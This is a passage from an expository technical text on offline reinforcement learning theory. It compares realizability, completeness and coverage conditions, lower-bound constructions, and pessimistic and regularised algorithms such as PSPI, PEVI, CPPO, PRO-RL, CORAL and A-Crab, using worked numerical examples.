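A class containing only the true values and the flat guess is realizable and complete, since updating either function gives the true values. Adding the zero function keeps the class realizable but breaks completeness, because its update, (0, 1, 0), is not in the class. Adding that function too makes the class complete again. Enlarging a class makes it more likely to be realizable but can break completeness, so using a bigger network, the usual remedy for a poor fit, does not reliably help here.

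Completeness matters because each record contains only one next state. The obvious way to test f is to average the squared gap between f(s,a) and r + γf(s′,π) over the log. The true values have an average squared gap of 0.162, because the next state's value is 0 or 1 and never the average. The flat guess has a gap of only 0.05, so the wrong function scores better.

The standard correction subtracts the smallest squared gap that any function in F achieves on the same targets:

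Ê(f,π) = L(f,f) − min over f′ in F of L(f′,f),

where L(f′,f) is the average of (f′(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π))² over the log. If F contains the update of f, the subtracted term is just the noise, and Ê estimates the mean squared Bellman error. With the first two functions in the class, Ê is 0 for the true values and 0.05 for the flat guess, as it should be.

With the zero function added, however, no function in the class fits the zero function's targets better than the zero function itself. Its Ê is therefore 0, although its mean squared Bellman error is 0.1, and no amount of data changes this. Without completeness, wrong functions can look correct, but the true function Q^π still does too, because the Bellman update leaves it unchanged.

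### Linear values with good feature coverage

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that linear features do not, in general, allow an algorithm to do without completeness. They consider undiscounted runs of H steps with rewards in [−1,1], where the value function of every policy is linear in d known features and the log varies as evenly as possible across all feature directions. For H = 1, ordinary least squares learns the values from a modest number of records. For longer runs, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant.

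The construction has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next special state and action 2 leads to the next ordinary state. Special states lead only to special states. The log contains every ordinary state with both actions, but no special states.

Each ordinary state-action pair has its own feature. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m vectors for action 1, divided by √m. Action 1 has the same value in every ordinary state, equal to the value of the next special state, so the current special state's value is √m times the next one's. The value therefore grows by a factor of √m with each step back from the end of the run, and small unrecorded rewards in the special states account for the increase.

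At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of 1 or −1 with mean r₀, and the first special state has value r₀m^(H/2). The algorithm must distinguish r₀ = 0, which makes this value 0, from r₀ = m^(−H/2), which makes it 1. With d = 8 and H = 10, the second mean is 1/1,024, and distinguishing it from 0 takes about a million records. Raising H to 20 increases this to about a trillion.

The same difficulty affects the choice of a policy. Wang and colleagues add a first decision between taking a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, so choosing well requires knowing that problem's value.

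They also show that this problem can be avoided with either completeness for the policy being evaluated or a small distribution shift at each step. A small shift helps since their bound on the squared error of least squares grows with the product of H coverage coefficients, one for each step. Over 20 steps, coefficients of 1.1 multiply to 6.7, while coefficients of 2 multiply to about a million.

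### Full coverage with realizable values

In that construction, the log misses states that every policy visits from the chosen starting point, so C^π is infinite. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would be insufficient even with all-policy concentrability, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their problem, the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy at every step, and F has only two functions, one of which is the value function shared by every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

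The only real decision is at the start. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states among a large number of intermediate states. A planted state leads to X, which pays 1 at every later step, or to Y, which pays nothing. The other intermediate states lead to Z or Y, but no policy can reach them. The problem comes in two versions:

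| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that another state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The log samples all intermediate states equally. In both versions, 1/8 of the records from these states lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. Z's reward would reveal the version, but the log has no records from Z, and coverage does not require any because no policy reaches Z. The algorithm can learn something only when the same intermediate state appears more than once, which is rare if there are many intermediate states. The value functions do not help find the planted states either, since all intermediate states have the same value.

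Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. If the log contained only states that a policy can reach, the algorithm could immediately identify the version from the share of records leading to X. The extra records cause harm because the algorithm cannot identify them as irrelevant. An online learner would avoid this problem by trying action 2 a few times.

The explicit constant is small, so with a trillion states the proof applies only to logs of up to about 500 records. But the number of records required grows without limit as states are added, even when the coverage coefficient and the size of F stay fixed.

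The result also does not depend on unreachable states. In a second construction, a mixture of policies generates the log, and several layers of planted states make Z reachable but extremely rare. The number of records needed is then at least on the order of min(S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))), where C is an upper bound on the coverage coefficient of every policy.

Completeness rules out both constructions, but it requires a very large function class. Applying one version's update to the other version's value function gives different values to planted and unplanted states, so a complete class must contain a function for every possible planted set. The number of such sets is exponential in S. Sample bounds usually grow with log|F|, which would then be proportional to S. The construction also depends on random transitions. If each action had a single possible next state, the obvious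 squared-gap test would contain no noise, and realizability with full coverage would be enough.

### Pessimism over a set of value functions

With completeness, pessimism again reduces the coverage requirement to one policy. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep every function that is consistent with the log, a set called the version space. For each candidate policy π, the algorithm does the following:

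1. Keep the functions in F for which Ê(f,π) is at most a threshold ε.
2. Take the lowest return that any of them predicts from the starting state, and call it L(π).
3. Choose the policy π̂ with the highest L(π).

The threshold is proportional to log(|F||Π|/δ)/((1−γ)²N), where Π is the set of candidate policies. It is just large enough for Q^π to pass the test for every π with high probability. L(π) is then at most J(π) for every candidate. If f is the function that gives the lowest prediction for the comparison policy π′, and e_f is its Bellman error under π′, then

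J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π̂)

≤ J(π′) − L(π′)

≤ (1/(1−γ)) × √(C_sq × E_μ[e_f²]).

The first two lines follow as in the bandit proof. The third is the earlier bound on prediction error, with the Bellman-error ratio C_sq of π′ measuring coverage.

The first line holds only if Q^π̂ passes the test. Realizability ensures this without completeness, because the Bellman update for π̂ leaves Q^π̂ unchanged, so no other function can fit its targets noticeably better. F must contain Q^π for every candidate policy π, since the algorithm's choice isn't known in advance.

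The argument uses completeness only in the third line, where a small Ê(f,π′) must imply a small Bellman error on the log. Xie and colleagues assume completeness for all candidate policies, but the argument needs it only for updates under the comparison policy π′.

The three-state example shows what happens if completeness fails for the comparison policy. Suppose this policy has the values in that example and F includes the zero function but not its update. The zero function passes the test, so the policy's lower bound is 0, although the policy is worth 0.45 and the log covers it fully. The algorithm would then rank any policy with a lower bound of 0.1 above it. If completeness fails for some other policy, that policy's lower bound may also be too low, but this cannot make the algorithm choose a policy worth less than its own lower bound.

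With completeness, the loss is at most of order

(1/(1−γ)²) × √(C_sq × log(|F||Π|/δ) / N).

If F satisfies the two assumptions only approximately, the bound gains a term that more data does not remove. The theorem also applies to comparison policies that sometimes leave the well-covered region. Time spent outside the region adds to the bound only to the extent that the remaining functions differ there, and the algorithm does not require the region's boundary as an input.

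The pessimism applies to the prediction at the starting state, whereas PEVI's separate penalties add up along a run even when no single value function could be that low everywhere.

### A version that a computer can run

The method has to evaluate every candidate policy, which is impossible for any realistic Π. Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), also by Xie and colleagues, improves one policy gradually instead. It starts from the uniform policy π₁ and repeats two steps for t = 1, …, T:

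1. Find the function f_t in F that minimises f(s₀,π_t) + λÊ(f,π_t), where s₀ is the starting state.
2. Set π_{t+1}(a|s) proportional to π_t(a|s) × e^(ηf_t(s,a)).

The first step searches for a prediction that is low but still fits the log, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second step shifts probability towards actions with high pessimistic values, and η sets how fast. The final policy uses one of the T policies, drawn at random at the start of each run.

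PSPI's loss falls as N^(−1/5) in general and as N^(−1/3) for linear functions, compared with N^(−1/2) for the full search. Halving the loss thus takes 32 or 8 times as much data, respectively, instead of 4 times. The general rate is the slowest because each policy depends on all the functions found so far, so the number of possible policies grows exponentially with T, and the error bounds must hold for all of them. Linear functions avoid this growth because their sum is also linear. Xie and colleagues consider the general bound conservative.

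PSPI also assumes more, because realizability and completeness must hold for the comparison policy and for every policy that the updates could produce. The log still has to cover only the states and actions that the comparison policy visits, but for each of these policies, a small Bellman error on the log must imply a small Bellman error on those states and actions. A finite C^π′ guarantees this.

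### A penalty for linear features

PEVI avoids the search over policies by using an explicit penalty. For linear features, Jin and colleagues replace the table of averages with a ridge regression at each step. If φ_i is the feature vector of record i, the penalty is

b(s,a) = β × √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)), where Λ = I + sum over i of φ_iφ_iᵀ.

With a separate indicator feature for each pair, the square root becomes 1/√(N(s,a)+1), almost the same as the count-based penalty. In the dosing problem, φ = (1, x) and all recorded doses are at x = −0.1 or 0.1. With 1,000 records, the square root is 0.044 at x = 0.1 and 0.30 at x = 1, so the penalty for the untried dose x = 1 is about seven times as large, but finite.

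The multiplier β is of order dH, up to logarithmic factors, for runs of H steps. If the log covers the feature directions of the optimal policy, the loss of the policy learned from K logged runs is at most of order d^(3/2)H²/√K. The bound falls to dH²/√K if the optimal policy uses only a fixed number of directions. Jin and colleagues prove that the method is minimax optimal up to factors of d and H.

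PEVI's guarantee requires a linear MDP, in which both the mean reward and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. This assumption is stronger than completeness for linear functions, which ensures only that the update of a linear function is linear. PEVI subtracts a nonlinear penalty and cuts off values that are too low or too high, so its estimates are no longer linear in φ. In a linear MDP the update of any function is linear, so the next regression can still fit it. Version-space pessimism needs only completeness, and Xie and colleagues show that it needs fewer samples, by a factor of about d, when there are few actions.

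### Pessimism over models

Another way to avoid the completeness assumption is to learn the environment's dynamics. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class M of transition models that includes the true one. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimisation (CPPO), finds the model with the highest likelihood on the log and keeps every model in M that is close to it on the logged state-action pairs. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models.

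The proof is the same as for the version space, because the true model remains in the set and the worst case is therefore a valid lower bound. The loss against any covered policy is at most of order

(1/(1−γ)²) × √(C × log(|M|/δ) / N).

Here C compares model errors under the comparison policy with model errors on the log, and C never exceeds C^π. The bound requires no completeness assumption because a model predicts the whole distribution of next states, and the algorithm can test that prediction directly by likelihood. The bound also has no term for the number of policies, so the comparison policy may depend on the whole history of a run.

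However, realizability is a much stronger assumption for models than for values. Uehara and Sun note that one can convert a realizable model class into a value class that is realizable and complete for a given set of policies. In the hard problem of Foster and colleagues, two value functions suffice, but a model class must include every possible planted set, so log|M| grows in proportion to S. The model-based guarantee then requires a number of records at least proportional to S, which is consistent with the lower bound.

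The benefit is greatest when the dynamics have a known structure. If a state has several components that evolve separately, the log needs to cover each component rather than every combination of them. With ten independent components, each with a density ratio of 2, the ratio for the whole state can reach 2^10 = 1,024. Uehara and Sun also study low-rank MDPs with unknown features, where coverage depends on the true features even though the algorithm must learn them.

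The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Assumption about functions | Error falls as | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version space | Q^π in F for all candidates; completeness for the comparison policy | N^(−1/2) | Search over all policies |
| PSPI | Both conditions for all policies it could produce and the comparison policy | N^(−1/5), or N^(−1/3) if linear | One penalised fit per round |
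| PEVI, linear | Linear rewards and transitions | N^(−1/2) | One regression per step |
| CPPO | True dynamics in M | N^(−1/2) | Search over policies and models |

CPPO's search is also hard in general, so Uehara and Sun propose a Bayesian variant that samples models from a posterior distribution and improves the policy a little in each. It needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

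### When the class contains only the optimal values

Many practical methods estimate Q* directly and never evaluate other policies. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that Q*-realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are not enough for these methods or any other algorithm.

In their problem, the first action is u or v. One has mean reward 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A, and the other has mean reward 1/2 + Δ and leads to group B. Each group leads to its own final state, where the actions are x, y and z. The log contains both first actions equally often but only z in the final states.

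| Final state | z | x and y, in unknown order |
|---|---|---|
| After group A | 0 | 1 and −2 |
| After group B | 1 | 0 and −2 |

The rewards can be rescaled to [0,1]. The best policy goes to group B and takes z, which the log covers with a coefficient of 2. Both groups are worth 1 under optimal play, so the learner can't tell from Q* which states belong to which group. But a learner that reaches group A can't safely get that value, because it has no data on x and y. If it takes z, it loses 1 + Δ compared with the best policy.

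To find out which action leads to B, the learner can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Alternatively, it can wait until the same intermediate state appears in records from two different steps, which takes about √S. For a loss of at most ε, the requirement is at least of order

(1/ε) × min{√S, 1/Δ²}.

A learner that confuses two actions with a small gap Δ loses only Δ in a bandit, but about 1 here, because the two actions have similar values only if the learner plays optimally afterwards. Logging whole runs does not remove the difficulty, since a related lower bound holds for such data, with 2^H as a third term in the minimum.

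This is consistent with the version-space guarantee, which requires F to contain the value function of every candidate policy. The policy that always ends with z is worth 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so F would have to be exponentially large to contain its value function for every possible grouping.

Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating Q* well and choosing a safe policy are separate problems, and they bound the loss with one term for each. Completeness or a realizable density ratio can control the estimation error. A gap between the best and second-best actions, or a regularised objective, can make it easier to choose a safe policy.

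They also show that a common form of pessimism can choose badly even when the set of possible value functions is small. Suppose there are two possible value functions. In the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Many Q*-based methods pick the function with the lowest optimal value, here the second, and follow its best action, y. If the first function is correct, this loses 1. A learner that instead compares each action's lowest value across the two functions, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, picks x and loses at most 0.02.

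Their analysis also covers conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used deep-learning method that penalises high values for actions outside the log. It is the first guarantee for CQL beyond tables. It assumes Q*-realizability, completeness and a log that a policy could have generated, and it measures return after a KL charge of strength α for departing from a reference policy. If λ is the weight that CQL gives to Bellman error and G is the class containing the updates, the loss is at most of order

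(H⁴/α²) × (λH² log(|F||G|/δ)/N + HC*/λ),

where C* is the coefficient of the regularised optimum. With λ proportional to √N, this falls as 1/√N. With a fixed λ, the second term never disappears, however large the log. The bound also grows without limit as α approaches 0, so it provides no guarantee for CQL without the charge. The lower bound shows that some such condition is unavoidable.

### Trading data assumptions against function assumptions

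A stronger condition on the log can replace a condition on the functions. The strongest such condition is push-forward coverage, which requires the log to cover every state that could follow any state-action pair, including pairs that no policy reaches. Under this condition, Q*-realizability is enough. Foster and colleagues' problem does not meet it because the log has no records from Z.

The table extends a summary by Liu and colleagues. "Yes" means that some algorithm needs a number of records polynomial in the accuracy, the horizon, the coverage coefficient and the logarithm of the class size. The density-ratio rows refer to methods that use a second function class containing d^π*/μ.

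| The log covers | The class contains | Further condition | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible next state | Q* | None | Yes |
| Every policy | Q^π for every policy | None | No |
| Every policy | Q* | Completeness | Yes |
| Every feature direction | Q^π for every policy, all linear | None | No |
| One good policy | Q^π for every candidate | Completeness | Yes |
| The optimal policy | Q* | Completeness | No |
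| The optimal policy | Q* | Completeness and a linear class | Yes |
| The optimal policy | Q* | Completeness and a large value gap | Yes |
| The optimal policy | Q* | Density ratio and a large value gap | Yes |
| The regularised optimum | Regularised Q* | Completeness or density ratio | Yes, for regularised return |
| One good policy | The true dynamics | None | Yes |

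## Two-policy concentrability and regularised algorithms

Version-space pessimism needs data on only one good policy, but its function class must contain the value function of every candidate policy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), Zhan, Huang and colleagues asked whether data on one good policy could be enough if each function class had to contain only one particular function.

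Their algorithm, PRO-RL (primal-dual regularised offline reinforcement learning), comes close. It learns the occupancy of a good policy directly, rather than evaluating candidate policies, and adds a penalty for departing from the data. Because the penalty changes which policy is best, the basic guarantee requires the log to cover both the optimal policy and the policy that is optimal once the penalty is included.

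### A linear program over occupancies

Write R(π) = (1−γ)J(π) for the average reward per step, which is the scale that Zhan and colleagues use. A loss of ε in R is a loss of ε/(1−γ) in J. R(π) is the sum of d^π(s,a) × r(s,a) over all pairs, so it is linear in the occupancy. We can therefore search over occupancies instead of policies. The candidates are the functions d ≥ 0 that satisfy the flow equations

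Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every state s,

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side is the share of time that arrives there. Every solution is the occupancy of some policy, namely the one that chooses actions in state s in proportion to d(s,a).

PRO-RL subtracts a penalty from the reward:

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α E_μ[h(d(s,a)/μ(s,a))].

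Here α sets the strength of the penalty and h is a strongly convex function. If h(x) = x²/2, for example, the average of h is half the second moment of the density ratio. The regularised optimum, π_α, is the best policy for this objective.

The algorithm works with weights w = d/μ and gives each state a multiplier v(s) that charges for violations of the flow equation there. The objective becomes

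L_α(v,w) = (1−γ)E_ρ[v(s)] + E_μ[w(s,a) g_v(s,a)] − α E_μ[h(w(s,a))],

where g_v(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s).

The solution maximises over w the minimum of the objective over v. If w is the density ratio of a real policy, the terms in v cancel. If w violates a flow equation, some v makes the objective arbitrarily low. The solution (v_α, w_α) is a saddle point, so changing v alone cannot lower the objective and changing w alone cannot raise it. When α = 0, the best v is the value function of the optimal policy.

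PRO-RL replaces the expectations with averages over the log and over a sample of starting states, and restricts v and w to function classes V and W. Each record enters through r + γv(s′) − v(s), which the algorithm never squares, so one next state per record gives an unbiased estimate. PRO-RL therefore avoids the noise problem that forces value-based methods to assume completeness. OptiDICE, the practical algorithm that inspired PRO-RL, instead uses a formula for the best w given v. That formula puts the unknown average over next states inside a nonlinear function, so one next state per record gives a biased estimate.

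The learned policy chooses actions in proportion to ŵ(s,a)π_β(a|s). If nobody recorded π_β, a version of the algorithm learns the policy by imitation, which needs little extra data compared with the rest of the algorithm.

### Competing with the regularised optimum

Zhan and colleagues' first theorem compares the learned policy π̂ with π_α. It assumes that the log covers π_α, with coefficient C_α, and that V contains v_α and W contains w_α. Suppose that the estimated objective L̂ is within ε_N of L_α for all v in V and w in W. Then

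L_α(v_α, ŵ) ≥ L̂(v_α, ŵ) − ε_N

≥ min over v of L̂(v, ŵ) − ε_N

≥ min over v of L̂(v, w_α) − ε_N

≥ min over v of L_α(v, w_α) − 2ε_N

= L_α(v_α, w_α) − 2ε_N.

The second line requires v_α to be in V. The third requires w_α to be in W, because PRO-RL chose ŵ as the best weights in that class. The last line holds because (v_α, w_α) is a saddle point.

The penalty then does its work. It makes the objective curve downwards in w, so weights that score almost as well as w_α must be close to w_α. For h(x) = x²/2, the mean squared difference on the log is at most 4ε_N/α. Similar weights give similar policies, which leads to

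R(π_α) − R(π̂) ≤ (4/(1−γ)) × √(ε_N/α).

Since ε_N falls as 1/√N, the loss falls as N^(−1/4) for a fixed α, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples.

None of the assumptions here has to hold for all policies or for all functions in a class. This is consistent with the hard problem of Foster and colleagues, in which realizable values and full coverage were not enough, because the density ratio in that problem is positive only on the hidden planted states, and W would need to contain a function for every possible planted set.

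### Where the second policy enters

The first theorem does not limit how much worse π_α is than π*. To compare them, let w* be the density ratio of π*. Since π_α is the best policy for the penalised objective,

R(π_α) − α E_μ[h(w_α)] ≥ R(π*) − α E_μ[h(w*)].

The penalty on π_α is not negative, so dropping it gives

R(π*) − R(π_α) ≤ α E_μ[h(w*)].

This step requires the log to cover π*. If π* visits a pair that the log lacks, the right side is infinite. If its coefficient is C*, the right side is at most αC*/2 for the quadratic penalty, because the second moment of the ratio never exceeds the largest ratio. (Zhan and colleagues use the looser limit αC*²/2.)

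Two-policy concentrability is the condition that C* and C_α are both finite. Zhan and colleagues introduced the name in a remark on this result. The second policy depends on the accuracy we want, because a smaller loss requires a smaller α.

Competing with π* also takes more data. The first theorem requires a sample of order 1/(α²ε⁴), and α must now shrink in proportion to ε, so the order becomes 1/ε⁶. Halving the loss takes 64 times as much data instead of 16. The explicit constants are very large. With γ = 0.9, both coefficients equal to 2 and a target loss of 0.1 in R, the stated bound exceeds 10^19 records.

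### A log that misses one state

Zhan and colleagues use a three-state example to answer whether the penalty is necessary. Each run starts in A, where action L leads to B and action R leads to C. B gives a reward of 1. C has two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the learner doesn't know which is better. Taking L is therefore safe, while taking R is as good only if the learner knows which action to take in C.

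*Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a log with the shares below. W contains two sets of weights, and V contains only the true optimal values, which are 1 in every state.

| | A, action L | A, action R | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the log (μ) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Safe weights | 2 | 0 | 2 | none |
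| Unsafe weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | none |

Multiplying the weights by μ gives the occupancies. The safe weights give the occupancy of going left, with half the time spent in A with action L and half in B. The unsafe weights combine action R with time in B, which no policy can achieve because R leads to C.

The unregularised objective does not detect this. With a value of 1 in every state, g_v is zero at every logged pair, so both sets of weights score 1/2 however much data there is.

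The quadratic penalty breaks it in the wrong direction. For h(x) = x², the average penalty is

- safe weights: (1/4) × 2² + (1/4) × 2² = 2;
- unsafe weights: (1/2) × 1² + (1/4) × 2² = 1.5.

PRO-RL therefore scores the safe weights at 1/2 − 2α and the unsafe ones at 1/2 − 1.5α, so it goes right for every positive α, however large the log. In C it has no weights to follow, so it picks an action at random and loses half of the achievable reward on average.

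### Which assumption fails

The theorem guarantees success, so one of its assumptions must fail here. Rashidinejad and colleagues argue that the coverage assumption fails because the regularised optimum reaches C, where there are no data. In their account, it gets there because the log contains both actions in A, and the penalty therefore makes the policy use both.

This is right if the penalty excludes unlogged pairs, because the regularised optimum then goes right 80 percent of the time and coverage fails. But under the usual definition of the divergence, the quadratic penalty is infinite for any policy that visits an unlogged pair. Weights on the logged data also can't represent time spent in C. The policy must then go left, so the regularised optimum is the safe policy, with a coefficient of 2.

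On either reading, another assumption fails: V does not contain v_α. The optimality conditions in Zhan and colleagues' appendix let us check this. They require g_v(s,a) = αh′(w_α(s,a)) wherever w_α is positive, and g_v(s,a) ≤ αh′(0) wherever it is zero. For the safe weights, this means

1 − v(B) = 4α, v(B) − v(A) = 4α and v(C) − v(A) ≤ 0.

So v_α is 1 − 4α in B, 1 − 8α in A and at most 1 − 8α in C. V contains only the function that is 1 everywhere.

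Adding v_α to V corrects the choice without any new data. The safe weights still score 1/2 − 2α, because v cancels out for a valid occupancy. The unsafe weights now score at most 1/2 − 3.5α, because v_α assigns C a lower value than B, so the impossible flow reduces their score. Adding a few records of C while leaving V and W unchanged would not help, because the unsafe weights would still have the lower penalty. The example therefore seems to be mainly a failure of realizability.

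### How much more two-policy coverage requires

The inequality that introduced the second policy also limits how badly the log can cover it. Since π* earns at least as much as π_α, the penalised objective can prefer π_α only if its penalty is no larger:

E_μ[h(w_α)] ≤ E_μ[h(w*)].

For the quadratic penalty, the second moment of the density ratio is therefore no larger for π_α than for π*, and is at most C*. If we measure coverage by the second moment, covering π* is enough to cover both policies. But Zhan and colleagues' proof requires a bound on the largest ratio, which can be larger for π_α than for π*.

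In a bandit, the concentrability coefficient of the regularised optimum can't exceed C*. The ratio of the regularised optimum's probability to the behaviour policy's rises with an arm's reward, so it is largest at the best arm, where it is at most 1/μ(a*) = C*. The second condition, that the data also cover the regularised optimum, therefore adds nothing, although Rashidinejad and colleagues list removing it among the advantages of their bandit algorithm.

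With several states, the two coefficients can differ. Suppose the rewarding action in C now makes up 1 percent of the three-state log, with the other shares scaled down proportionally. Going left has a coefficient of 2.02. The regularised optimum goes right 7 percent of the time, because this reduces the penalty without reducing the reward. It spends 3.7 percent of its time in C, so its coefficient is 3.7. Always going right and then taking the rewarding action has a coefficient of 50, and any policy that takes the other action in C has an infinite coefficient.

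The gap between the first two can be much wider. If R led to a well-covered state 99 percent of the time and to a very rare one 1 percent of the time, the regularised optimum's ratio in the rare state could reach several hundred, while going left would still have a coefficient of about 2. Even so, two-policy coverage is much closer to single-policy than to all-policy coverage, because it concerns only two particular policies and the second can have large ratios only in states it rarely visits.

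### Capping the weights

The simplest way to remove the second condition is to forbid large ratios. Zhan and colleagues add the constraint w(s,a) ≤ B to the linear program, where the user chooses B. Every policy that satisfies the constraint, including the regularised optimum, has a coefficient of at most B. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy whose coefficient is at most B, and it does not assume that the log covers a good policy. If B is at least C*, the best policy in this comparison is the optimal policy.

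In the three-state log with 1 percent of its records in C, a cap of 2.02 would limit the regularised optimum to going right 4 percent of the time.

With the cap, V and W must instead contain the solution of the capped problem, which varies with B. To bound the multipliers, the proof also assumes that μ is the occupancy of a single behaviour policy. The three-state log does not meet this condition, because any policy that takes R in A must then visit C. The sample size is still of order 1/ε⁶.

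### When the penalty is very small

The two policies are the same when α is below some positive value. Zhan and colleagues prove that w_α is then exactly the density ratio of an optimal policy (the one with the lowest penalty if there are several), so it is enough for the data to cover that policy.

We can calculate the threshold for the three-arm log. With h(x) = x²/2, the regularised optimum gives an arm the weight (r(a) − v)/α if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Putting everything on B requires a weight of 10.2, so v = 0.7 − 10.2α. A gets no weight as long as v is at least 0.6, which requires α to be at most 0.0098. This threshold is the gap between the two best arms times the best arm's share of the log, and a learner knows the gap only roughly. The KL penalty has no such threshold, because at any strength it gives every logged action some probability.

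As α shrinks, the value function v_α also approaches the true optimal values, with a gap proportional to α. Zhan and colleagues infer that, at high accuracy, the realizability assumptions concern the unregularised problem. That is right for W, but the three-state example shows that this closeness is not enough for V. The true values there are within 8α of v_α, yet PRO-RL makes the wrong choice for every α, because the difference between the scores of the two sets of weights is also proportional to α. Their theorem for approximate classes is consistent with this, since it divides the approximation error by α.

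### Penalising impossible occupancies

Rashidinejad and colleagues offer a different explanation of why the penalty helps. In a bandit, weights are valid if their total T = Σ_a w(a)μ(a) is 1. Let r* be the best arm's mean and π_w the policy that the weights produce after rescaling. With v = r*, the unregularised objective equals

r* − T × (r* − r(π_w)).

The objective multiplies the policy's loss by T, so weights with a small total can score close to the optimum whichever arm they choose. In the three-arm log, a weight of 10 on C and zero on the other arms gives T = 0.02. Always choosing C loses 0.5, but the objective is only 0.01 below its optimum. If V contains only the correct value of 0.7, nothing else penalises the small total. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every log size of at least 2, there is a two-armed bandit on which the unregularised method loses 1/6 with constant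 probability.

The quadratic penalty prevents this by keeping ŵ close to w_α, whose total is 1. In a bandit, an α of order 1/√N is enough to keep the total of ŵ above one half. The bias from the penalty is then also of order 1/√N, so the loss falls at the best possible rate instead of N^(−1/6).

With more than one state, totals that are close on average can still be near zero in a small share of states. A stronger penalty reduces that share but adds bias. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for contextual bandits, no choice of α achieves the 1/√N rate in the worst case, even if the log covers both policies and the classes contain both the regularised and unregularised solutions.

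One remedy is to require much stronger coverage. Zhan and colleagues show that PRO-RL works with α = 0, at the 1/√N rate, if the log covers every state that any policy visits and the optimal policy's share of time in each state is at least a fixed fraction of the log's share. The algorithm can then discard all weights whose total in some state is too small. The three-state example fails these conditions even if we add data on C, because going left never visits C.

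Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm, CORAL (conservative offline RL with augmented Lagrangian), charges for invalid totals directly. The augmented Lagrangian method is a standard technique in constrained optimisation that adds the squared violation of a constraint to the objective. For weights w, let d_w(s) be the share of time in state s that they imply, and d^{π_w}(s) the share that the resulting policy really spends there. CORAL subtracts

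Σ_s d^{π_w}(s) × (d_w(s)/d^{π_w}(s) − 1)².

This penalty is zero for every valid occupancy, so it doesn't change which policy is best or introduce a second one. In the three-state example, the penalty is zero for the safe weights and at least 1/2 for the unsafe ones, because the unsafe weights imply no time in C but their policy spends half its time there.

The penalty is hard to estimate because the true occupancy of π_w is unknown. CORAL rewrites the penalty as a minimum over another function u, which acts as the value function of π_w under an artificial reward. One version of CORAL also fits a model of the transitions, and the other uses a fourth function instead.

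CORAL only needs the log to cover π*, and its loss falls as 1/√N. But it needs stronger assumptions about its function classes. W must contain w*, V must contain the optimal values, and the class for u must contain the right function for every w in W. The first version also needs the true transitions in its model class, while the second needs a suitable fourth function for every u. These assumptions again apply to whole classes, the kind of assumption PRO-RL was designed to avoid. Rashidinejad and colleagues say that removing them may be difficult or even impossible. If the log doesn't cover π*, the guarantee doesn't extend to the best policy the log does cover.

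### Weighting the Bellman errors

A-Crab (actor-critic regularised by average Bellman error), by Zhu and colleagues, uses density ratios to check value estimates instead of to represent the policy. An actor-critic algorithm alternates between a critic, which evaluates the current policy, and an actor, which improves the policy according to that evaluation. A-Crab's critic looks for a function f that rates the current policy low relative to the logged actions, while keeping

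max over w in W of |E_μ[w(s,a) e_f(s,a)]|

small, where e_f is the Bellman error of f under the current policy.

Jiang and Xie show that if W contains the ratio d^π/μ, one of the quantities in the maximum is the average Bellman error under d^π, which determines the error in the predicted return. Because the Bellman errors are averaged without being squared, the algorithm can estimate each quantity from single next states and therefore doesn't need completeness.

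The only density ratio that A-Crab requires W to contain is that of the comparison policy. For other policies, it relies on pessimism to prevent overestimates. Pessimism requires the value class to contain Q^π for every candidate policy π, at least approximately. Zhu and colleagues also assume that a single behaviour policy generated the log.

In the three-state example, this requirement on the value class rules out the bad choice. The log does not determine which action in C gives the reward, so for any plan that goes right and then takes a fixed action, the class must contain both a function that assigns the plan a value of 1 and one that assigns it 0. Both functions fit the log perfectly, and the critic uses the lower one, so the actor goes left.

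A-Crab's loss against any covered policy falls as 1/√N, with coverage measured by the second moment of the ratio rather than its maximum. Its predecessor, ATAC (adversarially trained actor-critic), penalises the squared Bellman error, and its loss is guaranteed to fall only as N^(−1/3). Zhu and colleagues prove that ATAC cannot reach the 1/√N rate on some problems.

The table compares the conditions. For CORAL and A-Crab, the third column leaves out the requirement that the functions be bounded.

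| Method | The log must cover | The classes must contain | Loss falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-RL, against π_α | π_α | v_α and w_α | N^(−1/4) |
| PRO-RL, against π* | π* and π_α | v_α and w_α | N^(−1/6) |
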